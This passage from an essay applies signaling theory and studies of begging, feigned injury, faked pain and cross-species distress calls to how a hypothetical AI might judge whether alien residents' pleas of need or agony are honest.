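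In Johnstone and Grafen's version, each player's chance of survival without the resource is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each player knows only his own. The sender can choose a signal of any strength, and in the honest outcome a stronger signal always means greater need. Bergstrom and Lachmann compared this with "guesswork", where nobody signals and the donor decides based only on his own condition. For example, a donor who is the sender's full sibling gives the resource away if his own chance of survival without it is above 75%.

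Both players do better when the donor guesses without any signal, as long as *k* is below about 0.816. Relatedness is normally one half at most, so this covers nearly every case in nature. For full siblings, the signals cost the sender an average of 0.0625. The better decisions they allow are worth only about 0.036 to the sender and 0.010 to the donor, who also cares about the sender's cost. The exact threshold depends on the assumption that every degree of need is equally common. Honest signals might be well worth their cost to an AI in a world where nearly everyone was comfortable and a few were dying.

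An honest signal can cost more than its information is worth. The signal has to cost enough to deter a healthy sender, however rare healthy senders are, but the information is worth more when it changes more decisions, and that depends on how common each type is. If 99 out of 100 settlements were needy, all 99 would have to burn food to prove their need, and the AI would avoid one unnecessary delivery.

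A signaling system can survive even if everyone would be better off without it. If Philip expects anyone in need to signal, he takes silence as a sign of health, so a needy Robert who stays silent may die. Robert can't show that he has given up signaling altogether. If Philip sent water regardless of signals while Robert still used them, he would waste it whenever Robert was healthy. Neither can gain by changing his behaviour alone. An AI that could speak to the residents might end the signaling by announcing that it would send water to everyone, provided they believed it.

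There is some evidence about whether learners avoid the trap. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had pairs of simple learning programs play the game in 1,000 runs of 500 rounds for each set of values. With a strong shared interest and a low cost of helping, donors learned always to give in 95% of runs, and the most common result for senders, at 46%, was learning never to signal. With a weaker shared interest and a high cost of helping, 97% of donors learned always to keep the resource and 83% of senders learned never to signal. They conclude that the game gives players no incentive to signal honestly. This goes too far, because the sender was either always thirsty or never thirsty in any one run, so there were no changes in its need for a signal to reveal.

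### Signals that show only coarse differences

Full honesty, in which every degree of need has its own signal, is only one possible outcome. In partial pooling, senders with neighbouring degrees of need share a signal, as they did with "mild" and "severe" in the earlier vibration example.

Lachmann and Bergstrom (1998), in *Signalling among Relatives II. Beyond the Tower of Babel*, give an example with three kinds of sender. Without help, the desperate have a 30% chance of survival, the needy 60% and the healthy 90%. Some donors are better off than others and so readier to give. They found four stable outcomes for the same players:

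- Everyone sends the same free signal, and only well-off donors give.
- Each kind of sender has its own signal, and donors can tell all three apart.
- The desperate and the needy share a signal that costs 0.1, and the healthy send a free one.
- The desperate alone send a signal that costs 0.2, and the needy and the healthy share the free one.

Lachmann and Bergstrom proved that in any stable outcome of the game, senders who share a signal must be next to each other in need. The desperate and the healthy, for example, cannot send one signal while the needy send another. A donor responds to a shared signal as though it came from the average member of the group that sends it. If desperate and needy settlements sent an AI the same cry, the AI would do best to respond to both in the same way, which would give the needy more than their need warranted and the desperate less.

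Coarse signals can be better for everyone, because a system that must distinguish every type of sender can require costly signals. In the drought, suppose that one settlement in a thousand would lose 0.37 without water, just below the 0.375 at which the AI would want to help. To deter those settlements from signaling, the cost of a believable signal would have to rise from 0.3 to 0.37 for all the needy, and the AI's gain from each needy settlement would fall from 0.05 to 0.022. The AI would do much better to leave the cost at 0.3 and let the few settlements just below its threshold get water too.

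Misreading can also lower the cost of an honest signal. In a two-signal case that Lachmann and Bergstrom worked out, honesty requires a cost of about 0.09 if the donor always reads the signals correctly, but only 0.06 if he mistakes one for the other 10% of the time, because a liar gains less from a signal that may be misread. Since signals can cost more than they are worth, both sides may even prefer the less reliable channel. An AI with a shaky grasp of the residents' displays might therefore see less costly honest displays than if it understood them perfectly, though it would also make more mistakes about who needed help.

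Coarse signals also create a small incentive to lie, even between parties who want exactly the same thing. Suppose senders have only two signals, one for survival chances below 90% and one for those above. A sender with an 80% chance who uses the first signal will seem to have a 45% chance, the average for that group. He would give a truer picture by claiming to be in the healthier group. Lachmann and Bergstrom call this a "white lie", and the healthier signal has to cost something to prevent it. So a costly signal doesn't prove that the two sides are in conflict, and the sender who bears the cost may be the one declining help.

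Real begging seems closer to this coarse kind of honesty than to the exact kind in Godfray's model. In *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026) found that the begging of starling nestlings reliably distinguished only extreme states of hunger.

### Signals that are sometimes false

The hybrid outcome in Kane and Zollman's simulations, a mix of true and false signals, arises in the Sir Philip Sidney game when the signal costs too little to deter liars and the donor would give nothing without information.

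In the drought example, suppose 10% of settlements are needy and a bonfire costs only 0.1. If only needy settlements lit bonfires, the AI would send water to all that did. Comfortable settlements would then light them too, since water is worth 0.3 to them, more than the bonfire costs. The AI would stop responding, and then no settlement would have a reason to burn food. But if bonfires became rare and came only from needy settlements, the AI would benefit from responding again.

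This cycle balances when the AI responds to one bonfire in three and about 63% of comfortable settlements light bonfires, along with all the needy ones. A comfortable settlement then gains 0.1 on average by lighting a bonfire and loses 0.1 in food, so it does equally well either way. A bonfire raises the probability of need from 10% to 15%, the point at which the AI breaks even on sending water. The absence of a bonfire is more informative, because it means the settlement is certainly comfortable.

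In this balance, the AI ends up about 0.027 worse off per settlement than if nobody had signaled and it had sent no water. It gains nothing on average from its deliveries, and it cares about the food burned in signaling. Needy settlements gain about 0.17 each, because some of them get water.

In one set of simulations, Kane and Zollman let senders choose between a signal costly enough to keep everyone honest and one that cost too little to do so. Honest use of the costlier signal was the more likely outcome only when both signals cost very little. The simulated players copy whatever has done well so far, as evolving populations do. An AI could refuse in advance to respond to low-cost signals, so the result applies more to how the residents might have come to signal to one another than to how they would signal to the AI.

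### What the game leaves out

The Sir Philip Sidney game is played once, with the values known to both sides. An expanding AI might deal with the same residents for centuries. Repetition could discourage lying, since a settlement that lied in one drought might not be believed in the next, but it could also make lying more attractive. Suppose the AI counts the bonfires in the first drought and plans to send water to everyone in later ones if more than 20% of settlements appear needy. If a bonfire costs 0.3, a comfortable settlement breaks even by lying in the first drought, so the prospect of water in every later drought would be enough to make it lie. The AI would then overestimate need.

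The game also assumes that the residents know how much the AI cares. They might well doubt that an uninvited machine would send water at all. For a needy settlement, burning 0.3 worth of food for a chance of water worth 0.8 makes sense only if it is at least 37.5% confident that the water will come. If it is less confident, it will keep its food, and the AI will count it as comfortable. The AI could then conclude that the drought was mild when the residents just didn't trust the AI to help.

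Bergstrom and Lachmann also exclude signals whose cost depends on the response, such as a threat to keep burning food until the water arrives. A sender could use such signals to extract help by harming itself.

Finally, *a* and *b* are chances of survival, and the game is the same whether or not losing them hurts. A suitably costly bonfire would show the AI that a settlement stood to lose more than 0.3 in survival probability without water, whether or not anyone there felt anything.

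## How honest are signals of need and pain on Earth?

On Earth, animals and people in greater need usually show more signs of it, but these signs are only a rough guide. A chick's begging reveals little about how hungry it is, except at the extremes. Healthy birds of nearly 300 species pretend to be injured, and people can fake pain well enough to fool most observers. Many of those who are in pain hide it.

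Researchers can test how honest signals of need and pain are because they know or control the sender's true state. They can decide how long a chick goes without food, or ask a volunteer to hold an arm in ice water, and then compare the signal with that state. An AI that couldn't check reports of agony could at least learn from how honest such signals have been on Earth.

### Begging chicks

Nestlings beg by gaping, stretching upwards and calling. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido list 33 studies of whether chicks beg in a higher posture when they are hungrier, and 32 found that they do. But a consistent link can still be loose, like the one between a frog's croak and its size, so these results don't justify the conclusion many biologists drew, that parents could read hunger precisely from begging, as in Godfray's model.

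Researchers studied spotless starlings in nest boxes in central Spain to find out how much a parent could learn from its chicks' begging. They first fed each chick as much as it would take, so that all began full. They then filmed 24 broods of four or five six-day-old chicks during the early-morning peak in feeding. From three hours of film per nest, an observer recorded which chick begged first, which got the food, and how far each one stretched, on a scale from 0 (no begging) to 4 (fully upright).

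As expected, hungrier chicks begged earlier and stretched higher. Mutual information measures how much observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. By this measure, knowing the order in which chicks begged reduced uncertainty about how long a chick had gone without food by less than 1%. Knowing their posture reduced it by about 2.5%, and knowing both reduced it by 3.3% to 4.1%.

If a chick were equally likely to be hungry or full, a signal that removed 4% of the uncertainty would let a parent guess correctly only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The postures carried little information because chicks in very different states adopted the same ones. Even between the lowest and highest begging postures, the chicks' hunger levels overlapped by 64%.

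In the laboratory, researchers fed two chicks from each of 25 nests on a schedule and played them a recording of a parent's feeding call 30, 60 and 90 minutes after their last meal. The chicks stretched fully in 19% of displays at 30 minutes, 36% at 60 minutes and 48% at 90 minutes. If the three waits were equally common, seeing a full stretch would raise the probability that a chick had waited 90 minutes from 33% to about 47%.

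The middle postures were even less useful. Chicks rose to their highest posture at once and then sank back, so a half-raised chick was often just on its way down. Calls also added little, since only three of the eleven features analysed changed reliably with hunger.

In the laboratory, hunger generally explained no more than 6.4% of the variation in the time spent in each posture. When the researchers sorted these times into fine bands, they seemed to remove between 42% and nearly 100% of the uncertainty about hunger. The low figures are more believable, because each fine band holds only a few displays in a small sample, which can make almost any measure look informative.

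Parents may not need an exact ranking of their chicks' hunger. They fed a single chick on 93.5% of visits, usually within a few seconds of arriving, so they only had to find one of the hungriest. They favoured chicks that begged first, but also heavier chicks and those in good positions in the nest, whatever their hunger. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido suggest that begging is a case of partial pooling, or that it works partly by drawing the parent's attention and is not mainly a report of hunger.

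The laboratory chicks had gone without food about four times as long as the wild ones, but posture distinguished hungrier from less hungry chicks in much the same way in both groups. A full stretch therefore seems to show that a chick is hungry by its own recent standards. If alien displays worked like this, the cries of the worst-off residents might sound the same on a comfortable world as on a starving one. The AI could use the cries to decide whom to help first, but would need other evidence to decide how much help the world needed.

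### Rivals and relatives

In the Sir Philip Sidney game, a sender who cares about the donor has less reason to lie. Chicks that share more genes with their parents' other offspring might therefore beg more honestly, since taking food they don't need deprives close relatives. Caro, West and Griffin tested this in 2016 by comparing bird species, measuring honesty as the strength of the correlation between begging and need.

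Bebbington and Kingma (2017), in *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals*, accept Caro and colleagues' finding that begging was less honest in species where chicks had more siblings to compete with. They dispute the other finding, that begging was also less honest in species where the parents were less likely to breed together again. Caro and colleagues attribute this second pattern to kinship, because a chick can expect full siblings if its parents stay together but only half-siblings if they part.

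Bebbington and Kingma object that it matters whether the parents part through death or divorce. If one parent dies, the other may raise half-siblings with a new mate, and the chick shares only a quarter of its genes with each. If the parents divorce, as birds often do, both can breed again, giving the chick two families of half-siblings. Together these are worth as much to it genetically as one family of full siblings (2 × 0.25 = 0.5). Divorce made up about half of the original measure.

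A repeat of the analysis on the same 63 species used only the chance that both parents would survive to the next year. Begging was no more honest in the species where that chance was above 50%. The estimated difference in the correlation was −0.03, with a standard error of 0.10, so the analysis could have missed a real difference of up to about 0.2 in either direction. This result removes the evidence for a kinship effect but doesn't rule one out.

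Their alternative explanation is competition. In the 44 species with suitable data, parents that were likely to breed together again had smaller broods, so their chicks had fewer rivals. If this is right, the way a donor hands out help can affect honesty more than the donor's relationship to those who ask. Similarly, an AI that divided a fixed supply of water among settlements would make them rivals. Each might then exaggerate its need because it expected the others to, even if it would have told the truth as the only one asking.

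### Feigned injury

Some birds drag a wing along the ground as if it were broken, then fly off once a predator has followed them away from the nest. De Framond, Brumm and colleagues (2022), in *The broken-wing display across birds and the conditions for its evolution*, searched the literature and surveyed ornithologists for records of this display. They found it in 285 species from 52 families scattered across the evolutionary tree of birds, so it probably evolved several times independently.

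The researchers then matched each species with a close relative that had no record of the display, and tested whether 16 features of the birds' lives predicted which ones performed it. Eight did, and latitude was the strongest predictor. The model estimated that 34% of species perform the display when their range stays within 30 degrees of the equator, and 60% when it reaches between 50 and 80 degrees. These percentages are useful only for comparing the groups, because the researchers built the sample to include about as many species that display as species that don't.

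The display was also more common in species with exposed nests and short incubation periods. This fits the idea that it evolves where predators find many nests, particularly where they hunt by sight in daylight. More predators are thought to hunt this way far from the equator. The researchers expected more displays in open country, where a parent can see danger early, but found slightly more in dense vegetation. Contrary to another prediction, measures of how much a parent had invested in its eggs, such as clutch size, made no difference.

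Predators probably still fall for the broken-wing display because some birds with a dragging wing really are injured. Suppose that a fox gains 10 units of energy by catching an injured bird and loses 1 by chasing a healthy one. On average, it gains by chasing if more than one display in eleven is genuine. Animals can therefore keep responding to a signal that is usually false if they lose little when it is false and gain a lot when it is true.

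Many other animals feign death. Rubin and Kawahara (2023), in *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*, describe this in animals from beetles to birds, some of which add convincing details such as defecating or spitting blood. They point out that a feigned injury looks the same to the predator as a real one. The fox couldn't tell the difference by looking more closely at the wing, although it might learn something from how near it was to a nest.

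These birds fake weakness to a predator that wants to exploit it, although a bird that was really injured would do better to hide it. An alien population that had faced similar predators might be skilled at both faking injuries and hiding real ones. But the AI should be careful about extending this to pleas for mercy, because the birds' display is aimed at a predator looking for food and is weak evidence of how often animals lie to those who might care for them.

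### What pain behaviour is for

Pain changes behaviour in ways that protect the animal whether or not anyone is watching. It makes the animal pull a limb away from danger, guard a wound, and keep still while it heals. Williams argues that none of these behaviours seems to exist mainly to communicate. A limp, for instance, is usually a cue, because the animal limps to keep weight off its leg.

Injury often leaves an animal's nerves more responsive for some time, which biologists call sensitization. An experiment with squid shows how useful this can be. Researchers removed part of one arm from some squid and anaesthetized only some of these during the procedure, which prevented sensitization. Then they exposed all the squid to predatory fish.

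The sensitized squid were more alert and began to defend themselves sooner than squid injured under anaesthetic, so they were more likely to survive. Similarly, when researchers put the smell of a fox on the short route to a reward, mice with lasting nerve pain were much more likely than healthy mice to take the long route.

It's less clear what animals gain by showing pain to others, which uses energy and exposes weakness. Williams notes that observers have rarely recorded animals helping injured adults of their own species. Some ants, however, rescue nestmates injured in raids on termites and tend their wounds, in response to chemical signals. Facial expressions may be another exception. Mammals from mice to horses have a recognisable expression of pain that only those nearby can see, and those nearby are likely to be companions or family.

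So the AI might learn more about injury from how residents walk, sleep and choose routes than from displays aimed at it, if it knew how they behaved before the works began.

### Pain in front of strangers

The presence of strangers makes mice and people hide their pain, and it can also change the pain itself. In mice, mild social threat seems to increase sensitivity to pain, and strong threat seems to reduce it. The smell of a male experimenter causes stress in rodents that dulls their pain, so a mouse that looks comfortable in front of him may be hiding its pain or may be feeling less of it until he leaves.

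One experiment that Williams cites found that social threat made people report more pain but show less of it on their faces. An observer who trusted faces more than words would think they were exaggerating. The residents would have good reason to feel threatened by the AI, so a mismatch between what they said and how they looked would be poor evidence that they were lying.

Families also affect how people show pain. In studies of people with chronic pain doing household tasks, a spouse's aggression appeared to suppress signs of pain. Kind attention often followed these signs, but it also often came before them, so it is unclear whether people show pain to get attention. People who are more disabled may simply receive more help.

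Researchers are developing automated ways to read pain in the faces of horses and sheep, partly because the animals behave differently around people. An AI could likewise watch the residents from a distance.

### Faked pain

In 2014, Marian Bartlett and colleagues tested whether people can tell real pain from faked pain. They filmed volunteers who had put an arm in ice water and volunteers who were pretending to be in pain, and showed the clips to 205 observers in two experiments. University at Buffalo's *OUCH! Computer system spots fake expressions of pain better than people* (2014) reports that untrained observers did no better than chance, trained ones were right 55% of the time, and a computer program that analysed facial movements was right 85% of the time.

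In a brief training, observers watched pairs of clips of the same person, one showing real pain and one showing faked pain, and learned after each pair which was which. *Decoding Fake Pain*, a commentary published by the International Association for the Study of Pain, reports that their accuracy rose only from 51% to 54%.

Mueller's *Computers See Through Faked Expressions of Pain Better Than People* explains that people faking pain use the same facial muscles as people who feel it, but with different timing. The most useful clue was the mouth, which fakers open too regularly and with too little variation. The researchers suggest that spontaneous and deliberate expressions start in different parts of the brain, so people can't easily reproduce a spontaneous expression on purpose.

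A few other studies have given similar results. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, a review, describes a similar ice-water study with 26 participants in which a program reached 88% accuracy and human observers 49%. *Using AI to Detect Pain through Facial Expressions*, another review, gives almost the same figures for human observers. Alkhouli, Al-Nerabieah and Dashash (2023), in *Analyzing facial action units in children to differentiate genuine and fake pain*, studied patients instead of volunteers. They recorded the faces of 300 Syrian children aged six to nine during a dental injection, asked them to act out afterwards what they had felt, and compared the two sets of expressions.

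A program that is right 85% of the time could still do a lot of harm in a clinic. Suppose it recognises 85% of genuine expressions and 85% of fake ones, and 5 in every 100 patients are faking. It would flag about 4 of the fakers and about 14 of the 95 patients in real pain, so more than three-quarters of the people it flagged would be telling the truth. The IASP commentary adds that the mistakes would fall mainly on people who express real pain in an unusual way.

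Such a program also has to learn from known cases, and the AI would have none, for the same reason it would lack an index of agony.

People may do slightly better when nobody asks them to spot a liar. *Unveiling the Truth in Pain* (Zanelli, Lui et al., 2025) used clips of 27 young people. In some, an experimenter pressed a thin wire against the person's hand, causing light to moderate pain, and the person either reacted naturally or tried to hide it. In others, the person either felt nothing and pretended to be in pain, or felt only a light touch and kept a neutral face. Twenty-four women rated every clip from 0 to 10, without knowing that some of the pain was fake.

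| What the person in the clip was doing | How expressive the face was | How much pain the viewers thought the person felt |
|---|---|---|
| Showing real pain | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Faking pain | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Hiding real pain | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Feeling a light touch | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The viewers thought the fakers' faces were the most expressive but that the people showing real pain felt more of it. Zanelli and colleagues conclude that people can recognise genuine pain indirectly. But the difference is small, and the pain ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. If they followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of real pain would be higher than one of fake pain only about 55% of the time, which is no better than Bartlett's trained observers did.

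The women had also watched the clips in a brain scanner. One region, the pregenual anterior cingulate cortex, was more active on average when they saw real pain than when they saw fake pain. This difference doesn't show that someone could use a scan to tell whether the pain in a particular clip was real. All the viewers were young female students, so the results may not hold for other people.

Viewers gave the lowest ratings to people who were hiding real pain. People who felt nothing and were pretending to be in pain scored slightly higher, but the difference was too small to be reliable. An observer who relied on such impressions would give someone faking pain convincingly at least as much sympathy as someone hiding real pain.

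### Why onlookers discount pain

Doctors and nurses consistently underestimate their patients' pain. According to Williams, the underestimation is greater for women, patients with a psychiatric history, and patients whose pain has no obvious cause, and it is greater among more experienced clinicians. Most of the studies behind these findings asked clinicians to judge photographs, videos or written accounts, so the results might be different at the bedside.

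She explains the habit as a guard against cheats. People help one another far more than most animals do, and anyone who helps readily can be exploited by someone who fakes need. A tendency to doubt invisible pain would limit the losses and so, on her account, help make generosity sustainable.

It is plausible that clinicians underestimate pain to guard against exaggeration, but the evidence is indirect. They might instead see so much pain that ordinary cases stop looking serious, which would also explain why experienced clinicians underestimate it more. Clinicians also underestimate by more when patients express more pain, as a guard against exaggeration would predict. But a report of 9 out of 10 leaves far more room for underestimation than a report of 2, so some of that pattern would appear even if clinicians were merely imprecise.

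Even if evolution favoured this suspicion, it isn't necessarily accurate now, because it would have been shaped by how mistakes affected the helper. A helper who wrongly turns someone away may lose little, while the person turned away may lose a great deal. An AI that learned to judge pain from human judgments would probably inherit this bias in favour of the helper.

### Depression as a signal of need

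Gaffney and colleagues propose that depression and suicidal behaviour, which most clinicians regard as illness, instead evolved as credible signals of need for people who have suffered real harm and are in conflict with those they depend on. Their argument resembles the vigil example. Someone whose efforts bring little reward loses less by withdrawing from ordinary life than someone who is thriving, so a long withdrawal is better evidence of trouble than tears are. The theory does not imply that depressed people are pretending or trying to influence anyone.

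The researchers tested part of this with 1,240 people recruited online. Each read a short story about a fictional victim of physical or sexual abuse whose account others had reason to doubt. In some versions the victim only asked for help, or cried. In others she also showed signs of depression or was suicidal. People who read that she was depressed or suicidal were more likely to believe her, less likely to think her manipulative, and more willing to help. They were more willing to help largely because they believed her.

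The result fits the theory, but readers might have responded the same way if cost played no role. In one version, a girl's grades fall from straight As to a C average. Readers may know that abuse often causes such a decline and seldom see one without a cause. If so, her falling grades are evidence of harm, like a bruise. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to compare symptoms that are equally costly but not equally typical of abuse.

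Soper and Shackelford raised other objections. They suggested that readers might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. In *Response to: "Are depression and suicidality evolved signals? Evidently, no"* (2023), Gaffney, Adams and colleagues replied that this was impossible because each reader saw only one version of the story. That goes too far, since a reader who knew nothing of the other versions could still sense that a story about a girl in crisis called for a sympathetic answer. The team accepts that all the victims in the study were female, and that saying one would help is not the same as helping.

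A more serious objection is that suicidal people often conceal their intentions, which would make no sense if their behaviour were a signal. Gaffney and colleagues cite a review of 36 studies covering 14,601 people who died by suicide, in which 44.5% had told someone of their intent. The reviewers thought the true figure was probably higher. It is hard to explain with a single function why many people tell someone and many others apparently don't. The theory also requires that suicidal behaviour brought more benefit than harm over human evolution, which the team concedes it has not proved.

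Whatever the explanation, the study suggests that people believe visible deterioration more readily than a plain request. This is dangerous because those who describe their distress in words and keep functioning get less help, and those nobody believes may get worse before anyone acts. The review of suicides gives a strong reason to take such statements seriously the first time someone makes them.

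### Errors in both directions

A listener can correct for exaggeration by discounting every report only if everyone exaggerates by about the same amount, and the evidence from animals and people suggests that they don't. Some inflate their distress while others hide it, and the signals are too coarse to show which individuals are doing which.

Suppose half the residents near the works have a distress of 40 on a scale from 0 to 100 but report 60. The other half have a distress of 60 but report 40 because they are wary of the AI. The average report is 50, which matches the average distress. But an AI that prioritized those who reported the most distress would help the less distressed half first, and subtracting the same number of points from every report would not fix this.

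## Which safeguards of honesty would carry over to aliens?

The reasoning behind signaling theory should apply to aliens, because it depends only on what senders and receivers stand to gain or lose. The specific mechanisms that keep signals honest on Earth, such as the physics of a toad's croak, may have no counterpart on another planet. An AI could expect aliens to have reasons both to tell the truth and to lie, but it couldn't assume that any particular display was hard for them to fake.

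### What holds anywhere

The proof behind trade-off theory doesn't rely on genes, nerves or voices, so the theory should hold for the residents near the works as well as for nestlings and job applicants. But nobody can apply it without knowing what the signalers gain and lose by signaling. Researchers had to study the Princess of Burundi to learn how little the fish loses by darkening its stripe, and an AI would have to do similar research on every new world.

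Some psychologists study how alien minds might work, a field they call exopsychology, but they have only one inhabited planet to generalise from. A feature that all animals on Earth share could be something life requires or an accident they all inherited. If humans do something, that shows only that it is possible. It is safer to ask what a species must be able to do before an encounter like this one can happen. Residents who plead with an AI must be able to learn, act on their surroundings and coordinate with one another. They therefore probably signal to one another, and their interests probably conflict at times, but it doesn't follow that they scream or wince when something hurts.

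Aliens may not raise their own young. Barkow, in *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology*, imagines a species whose young hatch independently, like frogs, and begin social learning only later in development, so nobody knows whose children are whose. On Earth, distress calls often come from infants and bring a parent to help. A species without parental care might never have evolved a cry for help, in which case the AI could infer very little from its silence during the works.

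### What a powerful signal shows

Todd and Miller expect intelligent aliens to descend from social, sexually reproducing animals. These animals would have needed to attract mates and intimidate rivals, so they would have evolved to send signals. Most signals on Earth evolved to influence receivers for the sender's benefit, so Todd and Miller advise against taking any alien message at face value.

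Todd and Miller would judge a transmission by its power, its precision, its duration and the number of star systems it comes from. In their example, aliens boast of having 10 million battle cruisers, and the number of exawatts (billions of billions of watts) they use to send the boast is more informative than the boast itself. Todd and Miller borrow Zahavi's view that reliable signals have to be large, costly, complex or precise. The models don't support that view, but the example doesn't depend on it, because a weak civilisation can't send a beam that needs more power than it has.

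The power of a beam is almost useless for judging a report of agony. Suppose two civilisations send an AI the same plea, one with a thousand times the power of the other. The AI learns that the sender of the stronger signal has more energy available, but either, both or neither may be in agony. If the AI gave more weight to stronger signals, it would favour the senders with the most energy to spare and give the least weight to a population too damaged to run a large transmitter.

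Todd and Miller don't discuss pleas. Animals often signal to get help from parents and kin, but they set this function aside because aliens wouldn't be related closely enough to humans to care about human welfare. An expanding AI might care about the residents for other reasons, as in the drought example, and then a plea could benefit the residents even if they and the AI were complete strangers. The AI would have to judge whether the plea was true, and the residents' power wouldn't help it do so.

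A signal can be recognisable without being powerful. In *A Firefly-inspired Model for Deciphering the Alien*, Brooks, Janin and colleagues (2025) modelled an alien beacon on fireflies, whose flash patterns evolved to differ from those of other species nearby. Their program searched for a pulse pattern unlike those of 158 pulsars, stars that emit regular pulses, and penalised higher energy use. They argue that a receiver could recognise such a signal as a product of selection without deciphering it. The receiver would then have good reason to think that somebody wanted attention, but wouldn't know why, or whether any message was true.

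### Displays of unknown cost

People often do things to prove what is in their minds, such as writing a long apology to show that they are sorry. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) points out that such proofs rest on assumptions about how much effort mental tasks take. People can make these assumptions about one another because each person has one brain, with much the same limits. An AI has no comparable basis for making them about aliens.

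Suppose that residents near the works turn from grey to red. The redness might be an involuntary effect of pain. They might also be able to turn red at will, either with almost no effort, as a cichlid darkens its stripe, or only with exhausting effort. All three could look the same to a newcomer.

In an illustrative case, the AI starts with a 50% probability that the vibration causes agony and a 50% probability that the redness is involuntary. If the redness is involuntary, 80% of residents turn red when the vibration causes agony and 5% do when it doesn't. If they can redden at will, 80% turn red in either case, because they want the works stopped. Seeing one resident turn red then raises the probability of agony to 65%, compared with 94% if the AI knew that the redness was involuntary. Watching more residents would hardly help. If the AI saw that 80% of all residents had turned red, the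 probability would still be only 67%, because whatever allows one resident to fake redness allows the rest to do it too.

The AI could learn more by studying how the redness works, or by checking whether residents also turn red when they are alone. It could also watch how residents react to one another's redness, since they have far more experience of it than the AI. If they ignored a red neighbour, redness would probably be a poor sign of distress. If they rushed to help, redness would be worth taking seriously, although they might be responding to an infection and not to pain.

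A display can also acquire new meanings. Todd and Miller describe how evolution reuses old mechanisms for new purposes. Disgust, for example, first protected animals from disease, and humans now also feel it in response to lying and cheating. If the residents' ancestors turned red when wounded, their descendants might turn red when insulted. An AI that had worked out the original meaning could still misread the display.

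### Hearing distress in other species

The best evidence that a stranger could recognise alien distress comes from people listening to animals. In *Humans recognize emotional arousal in vocalizations across all classes of terrestrial vertebrates*, Filippi, Congdon and colleagues (2017) tested 75 speakers of English, German or Mandarin. For each of nine species, the listeners heard ten pairs of calls, with both calls in a pair from the same animal. They chose the call that expressed higher arousal, meaning that the animal was more excited or alert. Guessing would have been right half the time.

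| Species | Time since its last common ancestor with humans (millions of years, approximate) | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human (speaking Tamil) | – | 95% |
| Barbary macaque | 25 | 60% |
| Domestic pig | 95 | 68% |
| Giant panda | 95 | 94% |
| African bush elephant | 105 | 88% |
| Common raven | 300 | 62% |
| Black-capped chickadee | 300 | 85% |
| American alligator | 300 | 87% |
| Hourglass treefrog | 370 | 90% |

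The listeners did better than chance with every species, and the three language groups did about equally well. They relied mainly on pitch and on how much of a call's energy lay in its higher frequencies. They did much better with frogs than with macaques, which are far more closely related to humans. The two calls in each frog pair were recorded in very different situations, so they may simply have been easier to tell apart.

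Greenall, Cornu and colleagues (2022), in *Age, empathy, familiarity, domestication and call features enhance human perception*, gave 1,024 people a harder test, using pairs of calls from six species of hoofed animals. The calls in each pair were of the same type and differed only subtly. The researchers had confirmed how aroused the animals were from their heart rate or movement. Listeners identified the higher-arousal call 49% to 59% of the time, depending on the species, and beat chance for only three of the six. They correctly judged which call was positive and which negative 33% to 68% of the time.

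Telling positive calls from negative ones matters more for detecting suffering than telling how aroused an animal is, because a delighted animal can also be highly aroused. Maier, Ishiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Humans correctly assign emotional valence of rat vocalizations*, tested whether people can do this with rat calls that are too high for humans to hear. They lowered the pitch of the calls that rats make when frightened and when tickled, and played them to 29 people in two experiments. At a medium pitch, every listener judged the frightened calls negative and the tickled calls positive. Listeners made more mistakes at higher and lower pitches.

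This result is striking, but each experiment used only one original recording of each kind, so features peculiar to those recordings may have contributed to it. Maier and colleagues also chose pitches found in human voices. An AI would have to decide how to convert an alien signal into something it could interpret, with no known answer to check the conversion against. Rats also make the "frightened" call after ejaculating, so they use it less consistently than the experiment might suggest.

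Animals' reactions to other species are mixed too. In *Dogs’ reactions to motivations and emotions in conspecific and heterospecific vocalizations*, Faragó, Kocsis and colleagues (2026) played dogs the calls of other dogs. The odds of a dog approaching were nine times higher for friendly or distressed calls than for hostile ones. The researchers then played human and chimpanzee sounds to 178 dogs, and neither the caller's emotion nor its hostility explained whether a dog first approached or withdrew. The dogs may still have recognised the emotion, since a dog could notice that a stranger is angry without knowing how to react.

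### Does common ancestry explain it?

Filippi and colleagues suggest that land vertebrates inherited their ways of expressing emotion from early ancestors. If so, an AI can learn little about aliens from their results, because aliens would share no ancestors with life on Earth.

In *Humans recognize affective cues in primate vocalizations*, Debracque, Slocombe and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effects of ancestry and similarity of sound on how well people recognize emotion in primate calls. Chimpanzees and bonobos are equally closely related to humans, but bonobos have higher voices. The researchers asked 68 people to sort calls into threat, distress and friendliness. People sorted chimpanzee calls reliably, but not bonobo threats or any macaque calls. Ancestry can't explain the difference between the two apes, and the researchers conclude that both ancestry and similarity of sound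 play a part.

Related species can inherit similar voices, because land vertebrates make sounds in much the same way, by driving air past vibrating tissue. When an animal is highly aroused, the vibration becomes less regular and the voice rougher. *Crocodile perception of distress in Hominid baby cries* (Thévenet, Papet and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a distant relative of humans and other apes responds to this roughness. At a zoo in Morocco, the researchers played 24 cries of infant bonobos, chimpanzees and humans to four groups of Nile crocodiles. The human babies had been recorded either in the bath or during a vaccination. For each cry, the researchers counted how many crocodiles turned or moved towards the loudspeaker.

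More crocodiles responded to rougher cries, and pitch made no clear difference. Human listeners judged distress in the same cries mainly by pitch, so they rated the cries of bonobo infants, which have very high voices, as the most distressed whatever the situation. People normally know the baby they are listening to, and a rise in that baby's pitch is a good guide to its distress, but pitch is misleading when they compare species. Roughness seems to be a better guide across species, though the crocodiles were probably using it to hunt, since some approached underwater and some tried to bite the loudspeaker. The researchers played only cries, so they can't say how crocodiles would respond to other rough noises.

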